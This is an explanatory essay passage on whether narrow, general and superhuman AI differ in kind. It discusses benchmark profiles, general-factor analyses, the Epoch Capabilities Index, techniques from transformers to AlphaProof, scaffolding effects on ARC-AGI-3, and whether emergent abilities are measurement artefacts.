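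A model's profile can also change with its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon can use more or less inference compute, the computation a trained model performs while answering. On the 16-in-a-row measure, it scored 55.1% for mathematics and rule-following and 66.8% for images at its low setting. The high setting raised these scores to 97.5% and 69.9%, making mathematics and rule-following the stronger area instead of the weaker one.

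AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, separately measures what a model knows and how well it recognizes what it doesn't know. It contains difficult factual questions and instructs models to answer only when confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15, its accuracy is 70% and its hallucination rate is 50%.

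Different models lead on the two measures, and the most accurate model is far from the most cautious. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed at 8% by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name. Fable's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

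The hallucination rate can also change a lot from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A low rate is not necessarily a sign of ability, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Anyone designing a classification must also decide whether to count restraint as an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count it in their AGI score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it 5% of the company's overall index and factual accuracy 10%.

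### The evidence for a general ability

The main evidence on the other side is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. Benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks of the same kind. If this held everywhere, systems like X would be rare, and most reasonable rules would rank models similarly.

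Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to account for it. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI models with a method called principal component analysis:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
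2. Rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation among the models. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it serves as its general score.

If two benchmarks have a positive correlation *r*, the first principal component accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation in their scores. That is 90% for a correlation of 0.8 and 50% for uncorrelated benchmarks. With five uncorrelated benchmarks, it would be 20%.

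Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first component captured 90% of the variation. Its weights ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46, so the general score was nearly an ordinary average of the rescaled results. Such an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so finding a general factor doesn't avoid the choice between X and Y.

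In larger collections, a single factor explains a smaller but still substantial share of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but also finds that up to three factors are stronger than random data would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half, using a more varied set of benchmarks that includes images and computer use. Earlier studies also disagreed on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one that found a single general factor and another that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

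These percentages depend partly on which benchmarks the researchers chose and on the period the sample covers. A sample that runs from old, weak models to new, strong ones will show high correlations almost whatever the benchmarks measure. Krakauer therefore subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis. The first component still captured 77%, so progress over time explains only part of the pattern. He also found signs that the factor weakened after models specialised for reasoning appeared in late 2024, but only four models support that finding.

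Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the common factor in AI systems' scores on different tasks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all these abilities and developers work on each.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation in a weaker second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Those models were better at acting as agents, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from their general level. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. However, the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI did not regard it as strong evidence.

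High correlations are also compatible with very uneven profiles. If three models scored at human percentiles 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 in counting objects, the correlation would be perfect and a single factor would capture all of the variation. Yet every model would be above the typical human in mathematics and far below in counting. The rescaling in step 2 removes this gap by subtracting each benchmark's average. The general factor therefore describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people, which is the basis of most definitions of AGI.

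### Why a ranking does not supply a boundary

Epoch AI publishes a general score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method behind it, which can compare models that took different tests. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

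This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where capability equals difficulty. A computer estimates all the values together from the known results. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared through other models that share a test with each of them.

The resulting order seems fairly robust. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with a measure built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. But a single number loses detail. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

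The numbers are set by convention. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves". Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference *C* − *D*. The models would also stay in the same order. No value on the scale marks the start of AGI, and the scale has no maximum that could represent superintelligence.

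A boundary between categories has to come from some fact outside the scale. For example, 100 degrees Celsius is significant because water boils at that temperature under normal pressure. A wide gap between two groups of models might also mark a boundary, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability has risen along a roughly straight line over time. Particular abilities may still have jumped.

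Human performance is the most obvious alternative, but it is hard to place on this index because the formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all test-takers. If counting objects is harder than logical deduction for the models, the index will rate it as harder for people too, although Kelly and colleagues observed the reverse in people. A typical adult would therefore rank above many models on counting and below them on deduction. Anyone who wants to mark "human level" on the scale has to decide how much weight to give each test.

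## Do narrow, general and superhuman AI rest on different techniques?

The techniques developers use could also separate the categories. If general AI needed techniques that narrow AI lacks, an engineer could tell the two apart by inspecting the systems, without having to weigh performance on tasks as different as counting mugs and logical deduction. Many of the people who popularised the term "AGI" expected such a difference.

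### The core AGI hypothesis

Ben Goertzel named this view the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) restates it as the claim that creating and studying AI with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying much narrower AI. He adds that most researchers at the AGI conferences since 2006 have worked under some version of it.

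The view came with expectations that later events could test. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, reported that most AGI researchers did not expect to get a general system "by simply bundling special-purpose intelligent systems together". They also saw little sign that mainstream AI's results on narrow problems were leading towards general-purpose systems. An AGI project would often start instead from an architecture, a blueprint of the whole system that sets out parts such as perception, memory and reasoning and how they interact.

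According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), Goertzel thought deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most recent AI, would "run out of steam fairly soon". In 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already popular, he argued that improving such models step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computation.

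Goertzel called these models "closed-scope" AI. They look general because their scope, the range of tasks found on the Internet, is wider than any one person's. But he held that they cannot apply what they have learned to really different kinds of situations, as people can. That human ability is why the Internet is full of activities that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago. In 2015 he had written that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely "subsymbolic" system, one that works through learned numbers instead of explicit symbols and rules. He later conceded that part of this statement was out of date, because by 2023 language models processed complex language quite well.

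The hypothesis is compatible with general AI using some existing components, and Wang and Goertzel accepted that AGI projects share many techniques with ordinary AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he still updates, Wang (2007) lists neural networks, heuristic search and learning algorithms among the techniques that both fields use. He maintains, though, that putting them in a general-purpose system leads to "very different design decisions in technical details". If he is right, design might distinguish general from narrow AI even when the components are the same.

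### From translation to conversation and proteins

The technique behind most current language models began as a way to translate sentences. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network built around an operation called attention. It works as follows:

1. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers.
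2. From each list it computes three more. The query encodes roughly what information the token needs, the key what information it offers, and the value the information itself.
3. The model compares one token's query with every token's key by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A high total marks a relevant token.
4. It turns the totals into weights that add up to 1, mixes the values in those proportions, and uses the mixture to update the token's own list.

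To translate "She put the letter in the drawer and locked it" into French, a translator has to know what "it" refers to, because "letter" is feminine in French and "drawer" is masculine. Suppose that, for the token "it", the scaled totals are 2 for "drawer", 1 for "letter" and 0 for "she", ignoring the other words. The model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The new list for "it" then contains mostly information about the drawer. A transformer repeats this operation through many layers.

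Nothing in these steps is specific to translation. The original transformer had one half that read the source sentence and another that wrote the translation. For GPT, published in 2018, OpenAI kept only a version of the writing half and trained it to predict the next token of ordinary text. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and training reduces the penalty −ln *p*. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. Finishing "The capital of Peru is" takes some geography, and finishing a worked sum takes some arithmetic, so a model that predicts all kinds of text well has to learn something about many subjects.

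The 2017 translator was narrow under any of the level schemes, while Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. The central computation changed rather little between the two, but developers changed what the model trained on and what it had to predict, and they used vastly more data and computing power.

DeepMind used attention for a different purpose in AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues described in 2021. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain. Its input includes related chains from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses attention to pass such clues between a table of related chains and a table of pairs of positions. Some of its layers process three positions at a time,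 because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. A final module places each amino acid in space. In a blind test in 2020, the typical error in the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold 2 is in the Superhuman row of the DeepMind grid, though it is narrow and cannot hold a conversation. Like language models, it uses attention, but its triangular comparisons and final module are useful only for molecules. Knowing that a system uses attention is therefore not enough to tell whether it is narrow or general.

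In these histories, research on translation supplied the main ingredient, contrary to the expectation that mainstream work on single problems would lead nowhere general. They don't test the prediction about bundling, because OpenAI did not make GPT by joining a translator to a summariser and an arithmetic program. Wang could also fairly reply that training on every kind of text, for no particular task, was a very different design decision from training a translator.

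### From board games to proofs

Programs that played the board game Go used another group of techniques before language models did. In 2016 Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo, which chose its moves by exploring a tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree for Go is far too large to search, so one neural network suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The first network began by imitating human experts. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward. The network was rewarded for beating earlier versions of itself, a method known as self-play.

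AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017, learned without human games. Its network suggested moves, and a search that looked ahead usually found better ones. The program played itself using this search, and training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner. Each improved network made the next search stronger. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, but each trained network could play only one game, so the learning method was more general than the systems it produced.

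Developers can train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, rather than against an opponent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method in detail. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward, mainly for being correct. The training program then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

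DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began writing much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. This change is roughly the step from chatbot to reasoner on OpenAI's five-level scale.

The resemblance to AlphaGo has limits. DeepSeek also tried an AlphaGo-style search but gave it up, because a text can continue in far more ways than a Go game and the company had trouble training a network to judge half-finished answers. Its reasoning model explores alternatives by writing them down one after another, without a separate program to manage a search tree.

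In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used AlphaZero-style search again, this time for mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A language model proposes steps, the search explores combinations of them, and successful proofs become training material. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking up to three days on a problem. During the contest, it also trained on variants of the problems it was trying to solve.

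AlphaProof is narrow because it works only in formal mathematics. Agents built on language models have since proved research-level theorems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof that a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" in finite time under an outside force, and another group's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.

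Such results are some evidence against Goertzel's description of language models as closed-scope. He excluded from this class future models with radically new elements, such as a replacement for backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's numbers. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning still uses backpropagation, so reasoning models arguably belong to the class whose prospects he doubted. But his doubts concerned unfamiliar kinds of situation, many of which offer no automatic way to check success. Proving theorems is a familiar kind of task even when the theorem is new, and the system can use Lean to check its proofs.

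### A continuum with four routes along it

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Shane Legg, replaces the stages with a continuum of machine intelligence ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). Its model is the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

score = the sum, over all environments *μ*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*)

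*V* is the reward the system can expect to earn in an environment. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. A hypothetical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

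Genewein and colleagues use the continuum to justify rather loose definitions. They define an AGI as a system that performs at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and an ASI that does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only matched human experts on every task would fall between the two. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, so part of the "superhuman" stage would arrive before the "general" stage was complete.

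The continuum comes partly from taking an average whose weights depend on the programming language used to measure the programs. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may matter in practice and that real systems may progress unevenly. A smooth scale also doesn't show that one technique could take a system all the way along it. For example, people can rank vehicles by top speed from bicycles to rockets, even though improving a bicycle won't turn it into a rocket.

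The report addresses that question separately by describing four routes from AGI to ASI. The routes aren't mutually exclusive, and progress on one could help with the others.

The most familiar way to make AI more capable is to scale up models, data and computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many small changes, with a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. More computation helps with some problems more than others. Even in chess, trying every possible line of play is infeasible, and progress depended on better ways to decide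 which lines to examine.

Collectives of AGIs are another route to ASI. Copies of a program can share what they learn and exchange information much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would together amount to an ASI. Building each member of such a collective would require no techniques beyond those used to build an AGI.

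In recursive improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The remaining route is a paradigm shift, such as a completely new architecture or a new training method. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

The report includes a paradigm shift, so it does not assume that present techniques will be enough. It describes a relatively broad consensus that the current approach will not reach human-level AGI. In that approach, a model is first trained on human data and then post-trained, after which its weights stay fixed while it reasons and uses tools. One ability this approach lacks is continual learning, which means gaining new skills from experience without losing old ones.

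Genewein and colleagues regard such additions as evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes. The distinction is rather blurred. They treat Mamba, an architecture that could replace the transformer's attention, as an evolution, but count "completely novel architectures" as a paradigm shift. Suppose developers reach AGI by adding a new kind of memory to a language model. Goertzel could say that this took a qualitatively different design, and Genewein and colleagues could call it an evolution, even if they agreed completely about how the system works.

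### Narrow services that are jointly general

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a world in which general ability might never belong to a single system. He called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a design for faults. Together the services could perform every task that people want done, at a superhuman level, although none of them would be an AGI.

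Drexler's collection of services gets its generality from one service that develops new ones. If a customer needs software for a newly discovered disease, the development service can produce it. Wang and Goertzel's point about bundling seems to count against the collection, but it applies to a fixed bundle of translators, planners and image recognisers, which would fail at the first task its makers had not foreseen.

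Whether this amounts to AGI depends on what counts as "the system". Each service is narrow on its own, but the whole collection, including the development service, could meet an ability-based definition of AGI or superintelligence. People already attribute abilities to organisations as a whole. A hospital can perform surgery, read scans and run a payroll, though few of its employees could do all three.

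So far, developers have mostly built single broad models rather than the separately developed services Drexler described. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model as the leader in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. A broad model can apply what it learns in one field to another, and it doesn't have to hand a half-finished job to a different program that lacks the background. But developers also have models delegate parts of a job to other agents. Genewein and colleagues suggest that specialised agents may prove more efficient, in which case collections like Drexler's could still develop out of general models.

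### How one trained model can change category

Drexler's services show that several systems can together provide general capability. A single trained model can also fall into different categories depending on what people do with it after initial training.

Post-training can matter more than size. In 2022 OpenAI compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion adjustable numbers, with InstructGPT, a version trained further on examples and ratings from people. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion to those of GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which often isn't what someone asking a question wants. According to Genewein and colleagues, post-training and the stages just before it have begun to use as much computation as initial training, or more, which complicates rules that count training compute.

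Some apparent gains come from correcting a bad setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that Astra edited 0.016% of the numbers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% in its long "thinking" mode. Before the edit, the model had repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems. But an independent tester found that the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52% with thinking mode off, which is the default.

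Extra inference compute helps most reasoning models, as it did AlphaGo Zero. With search, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on Elo, the scale used to rank chess and Go players. The same network had a rating of 3,055 without search, which means it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The gain was smaller for DeepSeek's model, whose score on competition questions rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when it answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. The gains usually shrink as thinking time grows, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

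The scaffold can make an even larger difference. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tests models on the benchmark's unfamiliar games with two scaffolds. Its standard version gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for one model at six levels of reasoning effort:

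| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory helped much more than additional reasoning. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold and maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the standard scaffold, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

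The scaffold also affected the score of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Sol scored only 7.8% on the official scaffold, which discards the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran Sol with OpenAI's own memory features and said that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Results*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, since the two scores come from different scaffolds. Astra scored 62.7% on the official scaffold, so the newer model still accounts for most of the difference between those two scores.

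In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than Astra with the adapted setup, at 97.72% in ARC Prize's table of results. With the standard setup it scored higher than Astra, at 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The models' ranking therefore depends on the setup, as do their scores.

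ARC Prize argues that the standard scaffold compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. This argument has some merit, because a person playing the games can remember what she was thinking one move earlier. ARC Prize does not regard either score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended.

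Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. DeepSeek used this method to train a model called Qwen-32B on about 800,000 examples. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to Qwen-32B. The distilled model performed like a model trained with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning without having gone through it, so a definition of "reasoner" based on that technique would exclude it.

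Teams can solve problems that no member would reliably solve alone. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.) More attempts help when a program can recognise success. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance and ten thousand give more than 99.99%. Real agents' attempts are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The formula also leaves out agents' ability to divide the work and build on one another's results.

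Safeguards change what users can obtain from a model without necessarily changing what it could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Under Morris and colleagues' principle of judging models by their potential, the two should have the same capability level. A biology test that counted refusals as failures might still rank Fable lower, and a classification based on real-world effects could separate them completely.

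### The argument from shared techniques

These histories suggest an argument against capability categories in general:

1. The same techniques produce systems that people call narrow, general and superhuman.
2. If the same techniques produce systems in two categories, no difference in kind separates those categories.
3. Therefore no difference in kind separates narrow, general and superhuman AI.

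The first premise is well supported for existing systems if "technique" is defined fairly broadly, as in attention or reinforcement learning. A detailed enough definition would separate AlphaFold 2 from GPT, while a loose enough one would cover every computer program. The premise can't be reliably extended to superintelligence, because AlphaFold and AlphaZero are superhuman only in narrow fields, and a system superhuman at nearly everything might depend on a paradigm shift that hasn't happened.

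Even for current models, outsiders may not know enough to judge which techniques are responsible. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes in its own compact symbolic notation, recording, for example, the lengths of a game's mechanisms and the order in which to change them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world as well as neural networks. If he is right, a different technique contributed to the advance after all. But Astra may simply have learned in training that compact notes help. OpenAI credits "years of research" in initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Marcus complains that little is known about how the system works. A category defined by technique would be hard to apply when the developer keeps the technique secret.

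The second premise is false. A nuclear reactor supplies electricity and a fission bomb can destroy a city, but both use a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others. If each fission causes *k* more on average, one fission leads to *k*^*n* fissions in the *n*th generation. Operators hold a reactor's *k* at 1, so its power stays constant. With *k* at 2, as in a bomb, 80 generations lead to about 10^24 fissions, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in about a millionth of a second.

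The argument does support a more modest conclusion. If the same technique produces systems in two categories, that technique alone cannot separate them. This rules out any definition that sorts systems only by broad methods such as attention or reinforcement learning, but not definitions based on ability or effect, which allow one technique to have very different results.

Different techniques can also produce similar abilities. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions per second and evaluated them with rules that its engineers had largely written by hand. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second and had learned to evaluate them by playing against itself. A classification by technique would separate the two programs, although both are narrow systems that play chess at or above the level of a world champion.

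A system's dangers need to be measured separately from its techniques for the same reason. A language model that explains how a computer virus works and an agent that breaks into a hospital's network may contain the same trained model but differ in their tools, safeguards and number of copies. Nuclear inspectors similarly learn little from the fact that a country uses fission, so they measure quantities such as enrichment, the share of the uranium that is uranium-235. Enrichment is typically below 5% in a power reactor and about 90% in a weapon.

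## Is there a point at which AI changes in kind?

Fission also shows how a gradual change can have an abrupt result. If each fission causes an average of 0.99 more fissions, a chain reaction shrinks to about 0.004% of its starting rate after 1,000 generations. At an average of 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. The reaction switches from shrinking to growing as the average passes 1, even though nothing about any single atom changes at that point.

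AI could change in kind at some point even though abilities come in degrees and one technique can serve several categories. Some researchers have looked for such a point in abilities that appear suddenly as models get bigger. Others expect it when AI accelerates AI research so much that each advance speeds up the next.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add training compute, but particular skills are harder to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

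One example is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise at about 10^23. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much training compute.

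Wei and colleagues compared sudden gains in AI ability to phase transitions, such as water freezing. If abilities generally appeared this way, a category could begin where performance jumps. But they warned that better training data can lower the amount of computation at which an ability appears. They also suspected that strict scoring hid some gradual improvement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed that suspicion into a general explanation. Suppose an answer has *L* digits, the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. If the errors are independent, the model's score is *p*^*L*. As *p* rises steadily, the score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb suddenly.

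The effect is stronger for longer tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the job:

| Reliability of each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 50 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

When a model's reliability on each step of a 50-step job rises from 95% to 99%, a grader who gives credit for each step sees an average of two more correct steps, while one who counts only finished jobs sees the success rate rise from 8% to 61%.

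Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring method could explain sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. Even under strict scoring, a larger set of questions showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

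A gradual improvement in a model can still cause an abrupt change in how useful it is. If reconciling a company's accounts takes 50 dependent steps, an agent that completes them all 8% of the time is nearly useless, while one that does so 95% of the time could replace most of the manual work.

But the abrupt change comes at a different per-step reliability for each task length, so no single reliability marks the start of a new stage for all tasks. At 90% per step, an agent completes a five-step job 59% of the time. A 500-step job needs about 99.9% per step for similar odds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the number of steps in the longest task that a model completes with probability *s* as roughly ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the model's reliability per step. For even odds, this is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%.

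Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but by the 15th it had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The models made more mistakes when the context included their earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

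### Jumps that scoring doesn't explain

Some jumps remain even when scoring is continuous or gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on multiple-choice exams. This continuous measure also improved only after the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists several tasks with sharp jumps under partial credit, including translation between French and English.

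In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that luck accounts for part of the pattern. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They did this hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters: models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and models that had not. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size.

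Researchers usually train only one large model of each size. If one model happens to fail at a skill and the next larger one succeeds, they see a sudden jump, even though the odds of learning the skill may have changed only a little. Yet each model really had either learned the skill or failed to, and the results still formed clusters under a continuous measure. Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum size below which no run succeeded, well below the size at which most runs did.

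They repeated the experiment with language models by erasing the top layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 different random ways and retraining it on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The low scorers failed to answer in the required format. A sudden improvement on an exam can therefore come from learning the answer format rather than the skill the exam is supposed to test.

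*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside small language models when they gain a skill, using versions saved at different points in training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which requires finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The skill appeared abruptly, when the models learned which earlier tokens to attend to. The timing differed between training runs, and some of the smallest models never gained the skill. When the researchers copied 16 of the newly learned attention patterns into a version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the skill.

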